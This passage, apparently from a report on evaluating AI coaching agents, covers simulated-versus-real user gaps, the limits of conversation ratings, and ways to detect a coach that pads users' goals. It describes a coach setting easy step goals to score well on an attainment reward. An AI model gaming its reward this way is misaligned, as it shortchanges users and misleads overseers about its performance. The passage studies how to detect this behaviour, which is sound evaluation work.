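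Simulated users are also too easy to work with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers dealing with the same AI customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, who were more polite and gave more information up front. A simulated user of a coach might agree to any goal, and then the test wouldn't show whether the coach talks reluctant people into easier goals.

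Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. An error like this could distort a comparison between a coach that sets hard goals and one that sets moderate ones.

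A judge should therefore use several models and repeat part of the test with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller human test with both easy and hard tasks, to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

### Why ratings of the conversation are not enough

Researchers often evaluate coaching agents by having people or models rate conversations. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five coaching agents. These users, along with three professional coaches and a language model, then rated the conversations, including how well the agent set goals that were specific, measurable, actionable, relevant and time-bound.

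The professionals agreed fairly well with the users about goal-setting (an intraclass correlation of 0.48), and the language model agreed with the users slightly less (0.41). But a goal of 4,000 steps a day until the end of June could pass all five criteria even though our user already walks more than that. Asking users whether they are satisfied is unlikely to reveal padded goals either, since the goal-setting ratings in this study didn't predict satisfaction.

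### Telling padding from caution or the user's own wish

If a user asked for 7,000 steps before the coach or the app suggested a number, and ended up with 4,500, the low goal wasn't her idea, even if she later agreed to it. If she asked for 4,500 herself, the coach may have been respecting her wish. The judge can also compare how the coach handles requests above and below the forecast. A coach that accepts every easy goal and questions every hard one isn't just following users' wishes, although it may be acting out of caution.

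A cautious coach might give an easy goal to someone who is frail or easily discouraged, and raise it as she gains confidence. It has less reason to give the same goal to a healthy regular walker who doesn't mind missing a target. If both get easy goals that never rise, caution is a less convincing explanation for them.

Comparing copies of the coach that have different rewards helps here too. A cautious prompt should lower every copy's goals, so a difference between their goals suggests that the reward is responsible. The copies rewarded for attainment might still have learned to be cautious with everyone, but that would matter little, because the remedy is still to change the reward.

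If the coach sets equally low goals under every reward, the attainment reward probably isn't the cause, but the goals may still be too low. As with the earlier test of easy first goals, randomly giving some willing users harder goals would show whether the coach's goals are too low, regardless of why it chose them.
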